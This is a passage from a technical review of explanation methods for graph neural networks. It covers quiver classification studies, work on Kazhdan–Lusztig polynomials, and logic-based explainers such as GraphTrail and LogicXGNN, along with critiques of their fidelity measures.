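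To study the embeddings, the researchers summed the node vectors at each layer and used PCA to reduce the 32 coordinates to two. The subtypes formed separate regions in layer 3, and the first version of the paper describes subtype IV as the clearest. Graph size can't explain the separation, because every quiver in the plot has 11 nodes. In the original 32 dimensions, a linear classifier separated the four subtypes with 99.7% accuracy, compared with 45.5% for always answering "subtype I". The classifier is unlikely to have memorized the answers, because it has only 132 adjustable parameters and there are more than 32,000 quivers.

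The training data labels all four subtypes "D". He and colleagues consider the separation, together with the masks, "strong evidence" that a graph neural network can rediscover the rules known from theory. But the lack of subtype labels matters only if the subtypes would not have separated without training, and some of the differences between them are visible without it. In subtype II, for instance, a node at an end of the shared arrow can have five arrows, three from the motif and two from a triangle in its type A piece. No node in the other subtypes has more than four. Even a layer with random weights receives one message per arrow, so its output can reflect this difference.

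He and colleagues report no results for an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the 99.7% is due to training. The score also does not show that the final prediction depends on the subtypes. A network can separate two groups of quivers in layer 3 and not use the difference in layer 4. This network must discard the differences between subtypes to some extent, since it has to put all four in the same class.

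The masks and the embeddings are also not independent evidence. PGExplainer scores an arrow from the final embeddings of its two end nodes, and the network computes those from the layer-3 embeddings that the researchers plotted and classified. If the nodes of a 4-cycle have distinctive embeddings for any reason, quivers containing one will tend to separate in the plot, and PGExplainer can easily give the cycle's arrows a distinct score. The two methods therefore agree partly because their inputs are related. PGExplainer does add something, because its training rewards masks that preserve the network's output, which neither PCA nor the linear classifier uses. That link to the output makes a removal test worth doing.

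### Removing the highlighted arrows

In the first version of their paper, He and colleagues describe a scenario in which the network relies on unrelated statistical patterns, while artefacts of PGExplainer and their own expectations make the masks appear to match the known mathematics. To check for this, they removed the highlighted arrows from all 32,066 type D quivers and ran the network again. They expected it to classify what remained as type A, because a type D quiver without its motif consists of type A pieces.

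| Prediction after removal | Quivers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14,916 | 46.5% |
| E | 14,238 | 44.4% |
| D (no change) | 2,581 | 8.0% |
| Affine A | 264 | 0.8% |
| Affine D | 67 | 0.2% |
| Affine E | 0 | 0% |

The paper gives the shares for affine A and affine D as 0.08% and 0.02%, which are ten times too small. The first version also describes the test as removing nodes, but its figure caption refers to edges, as the published version does throughout, and the counts are the same in both versions.

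The prediction changed for 92% of the quivers, so Fidelity+ in its accuracy form would be about 0.9, a good result by the usual measure. But that score counts expected and unexpected changes alike. The network gave the expected answer for fewer than half the quivers and an unexpected one for almost as many.

He et al. suggest two reasons for the flips to E. PGExplainer may generalize imperfectly and highlight the wrong arrows, or some of the highlighted arrows may count against other classes rather than for D. In either case, the altered quivers may be out of distribution. Type E is the only class with infinitely many quivers of a given size, so they don't find it surprising that the network assigns unfamiliar quivers to it.

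The altered quivers are strange. Every quiver in the training data is connected, because each class starts from a connected diagram and mutation can't disconnect a quiver. Mutation deletes only arrows between two neighbours of the mutated node, and these neighbours stay connected through that node. But removing the complete motif always disconnects a quiver of subtype I, II or III, leaving at least two nodes without arrows, and these subtypes make up 79% of the class. The network had never processed a node without arrows, and none of its six answers, including "A", is correct for a disconnected quiver.

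This account of the flips to E is plausible, but it also weakens the evidence from the flips to A. If the network's answer for a broken quiver is more or less arbitrary, some of the 14,916 expected answers may be arbitrary too. For the flips to A to be evidence that the network uses the motif, removing equally many random arrows would have to produce far fewer of them, and He and colleagues report no such control.

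A breakdown of the flips by subtype would also be useful. Subtype I alone contains 14,586 quivers, so it could account for nearly all the flips to A. It can't be the only source, because three of the four pictured quivers flipped to A, and each belongs to a different subtype. The model still predicted D for the fourth without the highlighted arrows.

The theorem provides removals that leave an ordinary quiver behind. In subtypes I, II and III, the motif has two interchangeable nodes that carry no type A piece, such as the two leaves, and deleting either one leaves a connected quiver of type A. Deleting any node on the central cycle in subtype IV also leaves one. The network would probably classify almost all the resulting quivers as type A, but this would show little about its rule. Deleting a node from an 11-node quiver leaves 10, and the training data contained every type A quiver of that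 size, so any network that had learned its training data would classify them correctly, whatever rule it used.

This difficulty applies to any network that is almost always right. Such a network agrees with the theorem on altered quivers in the six classes because it is accurate, and the theorem gives no answer for the others to compare with. Evidence about the rule therefore has to come from legitimate quivers that the network gets wrong, and for this network those are mostly larger than the ones it trained on.

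### Larger quivers and long cycles

He and colleagues tested the network on quivers with 12 to 20 nodes. The classes are too big to use in full at these sizes, so they sampled from each.

| Nodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 12 | 99.6% |
| 13 | 98.7% |
| 14 | 97.7% |
| 15 | 95.5% |
| 16 | 94.3% |
| 17 | 92.0% |
| 18 | 91.1% |
| 19 | 89.4% |
| 20 | 89.1% |

An accuracy of 89% at twice the largest training size is far better than guessing among the classes, so the network has learned something that generalizes to larger quivers, though not the theorem itself. The researchers attribute the errors to the network's four layers, which they consider too few, especially for long cycles. Howard and colleagues leave open whether four layers eventually become a limit for their own network.

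A pair of quivers with 16 nodes shows that they do, provided that all nodes start with the same features, as in the tutorial's network. The first quiver is of type D, subtype IV, and has three parts:

- a central cycle of eight nodes, *a* → *b* → *u*₁ → *u*₂ → … → *u*₆ → *a*;
- one spike, *b* → *x* → *a*;
- a tail, *x* → *v*₁ → *v*₂ → … → *v*₆ → *y*.

The second quiver has the arrows *u*₃ → *v*₄ and *v*₃ → *u*₄ in place of *u*₃ → *u*₄ and *v*₃ → *v*₄, so the cycle and the tail exchange their second halves. A long path now runs from *x* through *v*₃ and *u*₄ to *a*. With the unchanged arrow *x* → *a*, it forms a cycle whose arrows do not all point the same way round and which has no other arrows between its nodes. Vatne's list contains no such cycle, so the second quiver is not of type D. Mutating at *b*, and then at each node along the new tail in order, converts the quiver into a single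 cycle of affine type A.

A network with four layers nevertheless gives both quivers the same output. The swap changes the neighbours of only four nodes. For example, *u*₃ receives messages from *u*₄ before the swap and from *v*₄ after it. But *u*₄ and *v*₄ have identical embeddings through layer 3, because three layers don't reach far enough along either chain to detect a branch or an end. The same is true of *u*₃ and *v*₃. Each node therefore receives the same messages in both quivers at every layer, and the pooled embeddings are equal. Whatever its weights, the network must get at least one of the two quivers wrong. A fifth layer would separate this pair, but a five-layer network would fail in the same way on a pair with longer chains.

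Depth therefore guarantees some mistakes, but it may not explain most of them, because long central cycles are rare in type D. Only 8 of the 32,066 quivers with 11 nodes have a central cycle of nine or more, and the same counting method gives a share of about 0.1% for quivers with 20 nodes. Unless the sample contained a far larger share of them than the class does, they can't account for many of the mistakes at 20 nodes, where the network misclassified about 11% of the quivers. Long cycles matter more in affine type A, where every quiver descends from one. Sum pooling may also contribute, because adding up 20 node vectors can give totals outside the range the final classifier was trained on. The published accuracies combine all the classes, so it's unclear from them which of these causes dominates, or how much worse the network gets at type D itself.

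The network's answer depends only on how often each kind of four-step neighbourhood occurs in the quiver, which limits what a faithful rule for this network can contain. Leaves that share a neighbour, joined triangles and 4-cycles all fit inside such a neighbourhood, so the network could be using signs of subtypes I to III much as a mathematician would. It can't be checking Vatne's condition for subtype IV as he stated it, because that condition allows a central cycle of any length.

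## Finding a rule the researchers did not know: two cases in mathematics

For affine type D, He and colleagues had no theorem to compare their network with. They knew that mutation produces every quiver of this type from a path that forks at both ends, but they wanted a list like Vatne's that would let someone recognize these quivers by sight.

### The quivers that are not pairs

Much of the list follows from type D without any machine learning. A path that forks at both ends consists of two type D quivers that share a node *c*. Mutating at the other nodes on one side of *c* changes only that end, so each end can take the form of any type D subtype. He et al. call the results paired types. There are ten, from I-I to IV-IV, and in each a piece of type A joins the two ends.

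Mutating at *c* itself can mix the ends. In the smallest case, *c* has four leaves and nothing else:

- If three leaves have arrows into *c* and *c* has an arrow to the fourth leaf, *s*, mutation at *c* produces three oriented triangles that all share the arrow *s* → *c*.
- If two leaves have arrows into *c* and *c* has arrows to the other two, mutation at *c* produces a wheel of four oriented triangles around *c*.

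Neither result is a pair of type D subtypes. To find out what else was missing from the list, He and colleagues examined the quivers with 11 nodes:

1. They labelled each quiver with its pair of subtypes, or "Other" if it was not a pair.
2. They plotted the embeddings with PCA. In layer 3, the "Other" quivers formed two clusters.
3. They ran k-means with *k* = 2 on the "Other" quivers alone, to assign each one to a cluster.
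4. They looked at examples from each cluster, with the arrows coloured by PGExplainer's scores.

The researchers noticed that the quivers in one cluster had a single central cycle, like the one in subtype IV, while those in the other had two.

### The theorem and its proof

Quivers of type V have one oriented central cycle, whose arrows may carry spikes as in subtype IV. One arrow of the cycle, *a* → *b*, also belongs to two further triangles. Their outer nodes, *d* and *d*′, have no other arrows.

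The rest of the family comes from mutating type V. Mutation at *d* removes *a* → *b* and leaves the oriented 4-cycle *a* → *d* → *b* → *d*′ → *a* (type Va). Mutation at *d*′ then gives two triangles again, now sharing an arrow from *b* to *a* (type Vb). If the central cycle is a triangle, mutation at its third node removes the cycle, which turns these three types into V′, Va′ and Vb′. Quivers of type Vb′ have two parallel arrows from *b* to *a*, although type D contains none.

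In type VI, two central cycles share a node *c*, and two extra arrows between the cycles each complete an oriented triangle with *c*. The wheel is the smallest example. A type A piece can be attached to *c* only if both cycles are triangles without further spikes. He and colleagues call this exception type VI′.

They prove that affine type D consists of the paired types and these eight others. The descriptions are precise enough to count the 11-node quivers by the same method as for type D.

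| Type | Quivers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Paired types | 20,083 | 77.8% |
| V, Va and Vb | 1,001 each | 11.6% |
| V′, Va′ and Vb′ | 429 each | 5.0% |
| VI | 1,008 | 3.9% |
| VI′ | 429 | 1.7% |

The total, 25,810, equals the number of affine type D quivers that He and colleagues generated by mutation for their test set.

The proof has the same two parts as Vatne's. To show that every quiver on the list belongs to the class, He and colleagues mutate each new type into a paired one. For example, mutating a type V quiver at *a* produces I-IV or II-IV if the central cycle has more than three nodes, and mutating a type VI quiver at *c* produces IV-IV if both cycles have more than three nodes. Every paired type can be mutated back to the forked path because each of its ends can.

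They show that the list is complete by checking that mutating any quiver on it gives another quiver on it. For instance, mutating IV-IV at the shared node gives type VI, and mutating type V at a node other than *a* or *b* on a long central cycle shortens the cycle by one.

### What came from the network

The network's contribution was to divide the 5,727 "Other" quivers into two groups. The mathematicians supplied the paired types, chose two clusters after seeing the plot, noticed the central cycles, worked out the individual types and wrote the proof. According to He and colleagues, a person could conceivably have found the same list by starting from the forked path and mutating exhaustively, but machine learning organized the examples quickly and spared them tedium. They did not test whether a simpler method, such as sorting the quivers by their number of triangles, would have helped as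 much. It is also unclear how much the edge scores added, since a central cycle is visible in a plain drawing.

The clusters don't show that the network counts central cycles. Every quiver in the type V family contains two nodes, *d* and *d*′, that each have exactly two neighbours and share both, and no quiver of type VI or VI′ contains such a pair. Checking for this pair therefore sorts the "Other" quivers exactly as checking for a single central cycle does. The network may be using a local feature like this pair, because a central cycle in an 11-node quiver can have up to nine nodes, while an embedding in layer 3 contains information from at most three steps away.

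After He and colleagues circulated their manuscript, they learned that Henrich had proved an equivalent result in 2011. Because they had not known the rule, this case is a fairer test of the method than type D, whose theorem they already knew. Henrich described the quivers as subgraphs of certain infinite graphs and grouped them differently. According to He and colleagues, his version treats type VI as a merged form of the pair IV-IV. Separating the types with one central cycle from those with two is therefore a convenient way to organize the list, but not the only one.

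### Predicting Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials

In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) applied a GNN to an unsolved problem. The nodes of their graphs are permutations, or orderings of *N* objects. An arrow runs from one ordering to another if swapping two objects turns the first into the second and increases the number of pairs that are out of order. The Bruhat interval between two orderings contains every ordering on a path of arrows from the first to the second. For three objects, the interval from 123 to 321 contains all six orderings and nine arrows, including one directly from 123 to 321, which swaps 1 and 3.

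Every Bruhat interval has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which is often just 1 but can have further terms, as in 1 + *q*. These polynomials are important in representation theory, the study of linear symmetry, because they describe the structure of its basic building blocks. The usual ways of computing them require knowing which objects each arrow swaps. In the 1980s, Lusztig and Dyer independently conjectured that two intervals with the same unlabelled graph always have the same polynomial. This is called the combinatorial invariance conjecture. It is hard to develop an intuition for it by drawing examples, because interesting structure appears only in intervals with hundreds or thousands of nodes (Google DeepMind, 2021).

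Davies and colleagues trained a GNN with four rounds of message passing to predict each coefficient of the polynomial from the unlabelled graph. Each node's only features were its numbers of incoming and outgoing arrows. The data covered up to nine objects, with 24,322 different graphs for nine objects alone after the researchers removed many redundant intervals. The network predicted the coefficients with reasonable accuracy, which suggested that the conjecture might be true. A network given a particular subgraph, inspired by earlier mathematical work, did much better.

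### The arrows that stood out

To see what the network relied on, Davies and colleagues computed the gradient of its loss with respect to each node's features. They kept the 1% of nodes with the largest gradients across the dataset and looked at the arrows between them. Then they restored the labels and counted the swaps these arrows represented.

With the objects numbered from 0 to *N* − 1, a simple swap exchanges two consecutive objects, such as 2 and 3, and an extremal swap involves object 0 or object *N* − 1. Extremal swaps were more common among the selected arrows than in the dataset as a whole, and simple swaps were less common. The network had never received these labels. The pattern appeared for the coefficients of *q*³ and *q*⁴, persisted across ten retrainings, and did not depend on the exact gradient cut-off.

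This is stronger evidence of a regular pattern than PGExplainer's masks for four quivers, because it combines many graphs and several trained networks. However, Davies and colleagues do not report a comparison with untrained networks. The nodes that extremal arrows connect might have large gradients in those networks too, because of their position in the graph.

### The formula and the conjecture

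The pattern led Davies and colleagues to divide an interval into two parts. In the interval from 123 to 321, for example, one part consists of 312 and 321, the orderings that put object 3 first, as the final ordering does. Ignoring the 3 leaves 12 and 21, which form an interval for two objects. Every arrow that enters this part from outside moves object 3, so it represents an extremal swap. Two of these arrows lead to 312, one from 132 and one from 213. These three orderings and 123 form a square, which is a two-dimensional hypercube. Larger intervals contain hypercubes of higher dimension.

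Davies and colleagues proved a formula for computing the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial from the hypercube and the smaller interval. Blundell, Buesing and colleagues (2021) give the details in *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* and say they discovered the formula while trying to understand the trained models. The formula reduces the number of objects, whereas the traditional method reduces the number of pairs out of order.

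A later version is easier to work through. Zannoni (2026), in *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions*, describes it for a related family of polynomials, the R̃-polynomials, from which the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials follow. To compute R̃ from *u* to *v*, one first finds the shortcuts. These are the orderings *p* in the smaller interval such that every shortest path from *u* to *p* first enters that interval at *p*. Then

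R̃(*u*, *v*) = sum over shortcuts *p* of *q*^(number of arrows from *u* to *p*) · R̃(*p*, *v*).

From 123, the shortcuts are 312, which is two arrows away, and 321, which is one arrow away. Since R̃(312, 321) = *q* and R̃(321, 321) = 1, the formula gives *q*² · *q* + *q* · 1 = *q*³ + *q*.

Finding this decomposition requires labels, because it depends on where object 3 is. But the general definition of a hypercube decomposition uses only the shape of the graph, and a graph may have several. Davies and colleagues conjectured that the original formula gives the correct polynomial for all of them. If so, the polynomial could be computed from any hypercube decomposition of an unlabelled interval, which would prove combinatorial invariance for permutations. The conjecture held for all roughly three million intervals with up to seven objects, and for more than 130,000 others with eight or nine.

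Tests on this scale are encouraging, but a conjecture can pass them and still be false, as another example in the same paper shows. In a separate project on knots, which used an ordinary neural network, Davies and colleagues conjectured a bound on the gap between two quantities that describe a knot. Several large datasets supported the conjecture, but the researchers then constructed knots that violate it. The bound they eventually proved includes an additional geometric quantity.

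### Where the conjecture stands

Mathematicians have since proved some cases. *Combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig R-polynomials of elementary intervals* (2023) adapted hypercube decompositions to prove invariance for one class of intervals. According to Zannoni, by May 2026 mathematicians had used a different approach to prove invariance for permutations when the numbers of out-of-order pairs at the two ends of the interval differ by at most ten. She still described the formulas for arbitrary hypercube decompositions as conjectural.

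In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, one of which claims to prove the combinatorial invariance conjecture. Specialists have been cautious. *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (Caselli and Marietti, 2026) leaves open the "eventual status of the claimed proof", and *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* (Esposito, Marietti and Paolini, 2026) says only that the manuscript claims a proof. But *PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) already treats the conjecture as resolved. Until specialists confirm the proof, it seems safer to call it a claim.

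A correct proof of combinatorial invariance would not necessarily settle the conjecture by Davies and colleagues. Combinatorial invariance means that the shape of an interval determines its polynomial. Their conjecture also gives a method for computing the polynomial, which must work for every hypercube decomposition of the interval. Invariance could hold even if the method gave the wrong polynomial for some decompositions.

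### A true rule need not be the network's rule

The proofs in both cases are about quivers and permutations, not neural networks, and their validity doesn't depend on how the mathematicians found the rules. They therefore leave open whether the networks use these rules. The Kazhdan–Lusztig network must do something else at least on the intervals it gets wrong, because the proven formula is always right. On the intervals it gets right, its predictions might depend on the hypercube, but the gradients alone can't establish that.

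An explanation can even be wrong about the network and still lead to a true theorem, because it only has to make people look in the right place. If the large gradients had resulted only from the nodes' positions in the graph, and not from how the trained network makes its predictions, the mathematicians would still have wondered about the extremal swaps, found the decomposition and proved the formula. One of them, in The Conversation article *Mathematical discoveries take intuition and creativity*, calls what they found inside the model a clue.

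A correct finding about a network can also lead to a false conjecture about graphs. Someone who found that a network sorts the Grid-House graphs by comparing the number of edges with the number of nodes might wrongly conjecture that any graph with enough extra edges contains a grid and a house.

A successful discovery is therefore weak evidence that the explanation method is faithful. Published cases are also a biased sample, because researchers rarely publish clues that led to no result. Mathematicians can work with unreliable clues because they can search for counterexamples by computer and insist on a proof. A chemist who extracts a rule about toxicity cannot prove it and may need expensive experiments to test it, so a misleading explanation can do more harm.

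Faithful explanations may still be better sources of conjectures on average. Zeng and colleagues built a system in which a language model trains small models on mathematical data, interprets them, states conjectures and searches for counterexamples. In a controlled comparison, evidence from interventions inside the small models helped the system choose which components to study, and the resulting rules generalized better. But on one problem in algebraic combinatorics, features from a sparse autoencoder did no better than random projections of the same activations (AUC 0.9854 versus 0.9855).

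## Writing the learned rule as a logical formula

In the cases so far, a person looked at highlighted graphs or clusters and worked out the rule. Several methods instead use an algorithm to write the rule as a Boolean formula, which combines yes-or-no statements using "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). Most of these methods choose a vocabulary of statements, fit a formula to the network's predictions, and then tie each statement to subgraphs that a person can recognize, a step known as grounding.

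A dataset called BAMultiShapes shows what such a formula might look like. It contains 1,000 random graphs, most of them with motifs attached: a house, a grid, a wheel or some combination. Graphs with exactly two of the three motifs belong to class 1, and graphs with none, one or all three belong to class 0. If H, G and W stand for the presence of each motif, the rule for class 1 is

(H ∧ G ∧ ¬W) ∨ (H ∧ W ∧ ¬G) ∨ (G ∧ W ∧ ¬H).

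An edge mask could not express the "not" parts of this rule.

### GLGExplainer: clusters of highlighted subgraphs

*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) introduces GLGExplainer and a dataset to test it, BAMultiShapes. GLGExplainer takes as input a trained network, a set of graphs and a PGExplainer mask for each graph.

1. GLGExplainer drops the low-weight edges from each mask, which can leave several separate pieces.
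2. A second, small GNN turns each piece into an embedding of ten numbers.
3. The method assigns each piece to the nearest of a few learned points, called prototypes. Each prototype stands for one concept.
4. It records which concepts occur in each graph.
5. A small classifier learns to predict the original network's output from these records, and the method reads a formula from the combinations of concepts it uses.

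For the Mutagenicity molecules, Azzolin and colleagues used two prototypes, P0 and P1. The formula assigns one class when P1 is present and the other when P0 is present without P1. Its predictions matched the true labels of 83% of the test molecules. The logic is trivial, so the explanation depends almost entirely on what P0 and P1 mean. Each prototype is a point in a ten-dimensional space, and the user sees the highlighted piece closest to it.

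The nitro and amino groups that count as the correct answer for Mutagenicity also influenced these pieces. Azzolin and colleagues set the cut-off in step 1 to the value that best recovered those groups. In *GraphTrail*, Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues also found that the PGExplainer code behind the masks had left out training molecules that lacked those groups. When they included every molecule, the explanations became more varied and GLGExplainer did worse.

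The replication also failed to reproduce the result on BAMultiShapes. The original formula matched 98% of the true labels, but the replication's formula matched only 46%, which is no better than guessing. This may be partly because GLGExplainer inherits PGExplainer's sensitivity to random seeds and settings.

### Activation rules: hidden units that fire together

Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024), in *On GNN explainability with activation rules*, build their vocabulary from the hidden layers. Their method, INSIDE-GNN, takes a two-class network and a set of graphs, and records which coordinates of each node's embedding are active, meaning above zero. An activation rule pairs a set of coordinates with a class. A graph supports the rule if the network assigns it to that class and at least one of its nodes has all those coordinates active.

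In the toy example, each node has six coordinates, and the rule links coordinates 1 and 6 to class 1. Both class 1 graphs support the rule, and in the two class 0 graphs, coordinates 1 and 6 are never active at the same node.

A layer with many coordinates has an enormous number of possible rules, so INSIDE-GNN searches for surprising ones. Each coordinate expected to be active with probability *p* adds −log₂ *p* to a rule's surprise. In the toy example, the probabilities for the two coordinates are 0.72 and 0.34 at a node of one graph and 0.99 and 0.47 at a node of the other, for a total of 3.13. The method weighs this total against the rule's complexity, which is 1 plus 0.6 for each coordinate, or 2.2 here. It then updates the expected probabilities, so that the next rule must add new information, and repeats the search. Finally, it looks for subgraphs or other properties that characterize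 the nodes behind each rule.

The example also shows that a rule can include unnecessary coordinates. Coordinate 1 is never active in the class 0 graphs, so it separates the classes without coordinate 6. Like probes, activation rules may also use coordinates that the next layer gives almost no weight.

### GraphTrail: computation trees ranked by Shapley value

GraphTrail uses computation trees, which record how messages reach a node. Each tree starts at a node and branches to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, and so on, with one step per network layer. Two nodes with the same tree always get the same embedding. A graph with 30 nodes has at most 30 different trees, so the vocabulary is far smaller than the set of all subgraphs.

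1. GraphTrail lists the distinct trees in the training graphs and counts how often each occurs in each graph.
2. It estimates each tree's Shapley value, the average amount by which including the tree improves the network's predictions, taken over many subsets of the other trees.
3. It keeps the *k* trees with the highest values.
4. A symbolic regression program searches for a short Boolean formula over the presence of these trees that reproduces the network's predictions.
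5. GraphTrail replaces each tree in the formula with the neighbourhood that most often produces it.

As an example of step 2, suppose there are only two trees, A and B. The network's loss is 0.69 with neither, 0.30 with A alone, 0.60 with B alone and 0.10 with both. Including A reduces the loss by 0.39 if B is absent and by 0.50 if B is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.445. B's Shapley value is 0.145. The two values add up to the total reduction in loss, 0.59.

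GraphTrail leaves out a tree by omitting the corresponding nodes from the pooling step. The other nodes keep their normal embeddings, which is an advantage over deleting edges, although the pooled embedding may still be out of distribution. The loss compares the predictions with the true labels, which is less helpful because a tree that causes many of the network's mistakes can get a low value and be excluded from the formula.

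Armgaan and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of test graphs on which the formula and the network agree. They also tested a version of GLGExplainer that replaces each cluster with a single drawn subgraph, so a concept is present only if that subgraph occurs in the graph.

| Method | BAMultiShapes | MUTAG | Mutagenicity | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphTrail | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
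| GLGExplainer, clusters | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| GLGExplainer, drawn subgraphs | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The last two rows show that a formula over clusters can lose much of its fidelity when read as a formula over subgraphs. GraphTrail's scores are for trees, and Armgaan and colleagues did not repeat the test with the subgraphs that GraphTrail displays.

GraphTrail acknowledges that different subgraphs can produce the same computation tree. For example, if all nodes have the same features, a node in a ring of six has the same tree as a node in a triangle, so GraphTrail could draw that tree as a triangle or as part of a ring with no change in fidelity. Which one the user sees depends on which neighbourhood is more common in the data, and reveals nothing further about the network. The formulas also record only whether a tree is present, not how many times it occurs.

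### One LogicXGNN rule, step by step

*LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about a node that combine the shape of its neighbourhood with a threshold on its embedding. The paper's worked example has five small graphs in two classes, and every node has a degree and a type, A or B. A network with one message-passing layer and two coordinates per node classifies all five graphs correctly.

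1. **Threshold.** A decision tree, which classifies by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, examines the pooled embeddings. It finds that the first coordinate is enough to separate the classes, with a threshold of 0.18.
2. **Predicates.** Each node gets a code for the shape of its neighbourhood and a 1 or 0 for whether its own first coordinate reaches 0.18. Six combinations occur, which become the predicates p₁ to p₆. For example, p₃ combines the shape of a node with two edges with the value 1.
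3. **Table.** For each graph, LogicXGNN records which predicates hold for at least one node. The first graph's record is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0.
4. **Formula.** A second decision tree predicts the class from these records and needs only one question. If some node satisfies p₃, the graph belongs to class 1, and otherwise it belongs to class 0.
5. **Grounding.** Some predicates share a shape and differ only in the threshold value, so further decision trees distinguish them by the input features. For example, p₁ requires a central node of type A and p₂ one of type B. Only p₃ has its shape, so it needs no such condition.

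The final rule is that a graph belongs to class 1 if and only if it has a node with exactly two edges.

This readable rule is not quite equivalent to p₃. Each node in a triangle has two edges, but its two neighbours are also joined to each other, so its neighbourhood has a different shape. The readable rule therefore puts a triangle in class 1, while the rule with p₃ puts it in class 0. The readable rule also drops the condition on the embedding. These differences don't matter on the five training graphs but could matter on new ones.

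The network averages over nodes rather than checking whether any single node passes a threshold. If one node out of ten has a first coordinate of 0.9 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.09, which is below the threshold of 0.18 even though one node is far above it. The second decision tree has to make up for this difference by finding predicates that happen to predict the result.

LogicXGNN also builds its table only from training graphs that the network classifies correctly. This makes the formula cleaner, but it excludes the graphs that could best show where the network's rule differs from the true one.

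Formulas for real data are harder to read. With a tree of depth three, the formula for mutagenic molecules is

(¬p₂ ∧ p₂₀ ∧ ¬p₆₆) ∨ (p₂ ∧ ¬p₃₈ ∧ ¬p₆₄) ∨ (p₂ ∧ p₃₈ ∧ p₁₇),

and a predicate may need a grounding rule of its own. One predicate from another molecular dataset holds in either of two cases. In the first, a particular atom is oxygen and at least one bond in a group of four joins carbon to oxygen. In the second, that atom is not oxygen, at least two of the four bonds join carbon to oxygen, and none joins carbon to nitrogen.

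### Fidelity on real subgraphs

Geng and colleagues criticize earlier methods for measuring fidelity with abstract concepts, such as GLGExplainer's clusters or GraphTrail's trees, but showing users subgraphs. A user who looks for those subgraphs in a real graph may get a different answer than the formula gives.

They propose data-grounded fidelity, which tests the formula in the form that users see. For the earlier methods, a concept counts as present only if its displayed subgraph occurs in the graph. A prediction counts as correct only if exactly one of the two class formulas is true and the network predicts that class. The score gives each class equal weight.

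The table compares both kinds of fidelity, in percent, on graph neural networks that Geng and colleagues trained. BBBP contains molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier, and IMDB contains graphs linking actors who appeared together.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, concepts | GLGExplainer, grounded | GraphTrail, concepts | GraphTrail, grounded | LogicXGNN, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
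| BAMultiShapes | 57.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| BBBP | 52.5 | no rules | 97.2 | 50.0 | 85.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2 | 39.0 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| NCI1 | 58.1 | 9.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB | 53.5 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 35.4 | 74.2 |

LogicXGNN beats the better of the two earlier methods by 21 percentage points on average, though by only 3 on BAMultiShapes.

The same researchers designed the metric and the winning method, LogicXGNN, and some details of the test favour their method. LogicXGNN's predicates can count as present when a neighbourhood satisfies the grounding rule, while the other methods' predicates need an exact copy of the displayed subgraph. LogicXGNN takes its formulas from a decision tree, which always gives exactly one class, so it never loses points for ambiguity. Geng and colleagues also report its best result across several tree depths.

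Some of GraphTrail's losses come from a programming error. The code that converts trees into subgraphs relies on the assumption that two lists of nodes are in the same order, which a comment in the code marks as incorrect. The error can label an atom with the wrong element and produce impossible molecules, such as one with hydrogen in a ring. A corrected version might score better.

GraphTrail falls from 97.2 to 50.0 on BBBP partly because none of its subgraphs there occurs in the dataset, so the formula gives every molecule the same answer. A constant answer scores exactly 50% when each class has equal weight. The original fidelity counts all graphs equally, so a constant answer could have scored well above 50% on it. Some of the drop may therefore come from the change in weighting.

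The paper's introduction exaggerates the case against GraphTrail. It gives GraphTrail's fidelity for concepts on Mutagenicity as 66% and describes all its subgraphs as chemically invalid. In the paper's own tables, the score for concepts is 74%, 66% is the grounded score, and 62% of the subgraphs are valid. The central criticism still holds, since Armgaan and colleagues found the same problem in GLGExplainer in an earlier test.

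### When the formula matches the dataset's rule

Geng and colleagues report that LogicXGNN recovers the complete rule for BAMultiShapes with a tree of depth ten, and that parts of it already appear at depth five. This is weaker evidence than it seems. They give the true rule as

(H ∧ W) ∨ (H ∧ G) ∨ (W ∧ G),

which wrongly includes graphs with all three motifs. One of the two clauses they cite from the depth-five formula, p₂₈₀ ∧ p₁₁₃, is supposed to represent a wheel and a grid. But the published formula assigns a graph to class 1 both with and without p₁₁₃ when the other conditions in that clause hold, so p₁₁₃ has no effect.

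More importantly, the network being explained was correct on only 80.5% of the graphs. The dataset's true rule would therefore agree with the network only about 80% of the time, close to LogicXGNN's fidelity of 82.7%. A formula that recovered the true rule perfectly would be a plausible explanation, but it would not capture where the network departs from that rule.

High fidelity can also be uninformative. On BAMultiShapes, LogicXGNN reached 100% fidelity for two architectures whose accuracy was 47.5%, and GraphTrail reached 100% for one whose accuracy was 50%. Those networks probably gave every graph the same answer, which a formula can reproduce without containing any motif. A fidelity score needs a baseline, such as the best score that a constant answer could get.

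### Rules proved to hold for every graph

All these formulas fit the network's predictions on a sample, but they might fail on other graphs. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, look for rules they can prove are sound for a network, meaning that on every possible graph, the network makes the rule's prediction wherever the rule's condition holds.

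Their networks work on knowledge graphs, in which nodes are entities, such as people or universities, and edges are relations of several kinds, such as "advisor of". The proofs need the following restrictions:

- The network aggregates messages by taking their mean.
- Its weights are never negative, although the added constants can be.
- Its activation functions are continuous, never decrease as their input grows, and never give negative values.
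- It assigns a label to a node when the node's score reaches a fixed threshold.

Under these conditions, adding a label to any node can never lower a score.

Morris and Horrocks consider rules built from labels, "and", "or" and "has at least *n* neighbours such that". They prove that every sound rule of this kind follows from simpler sound rules, which mention only the node's own labels and whether it has any neighbour through a given relation.

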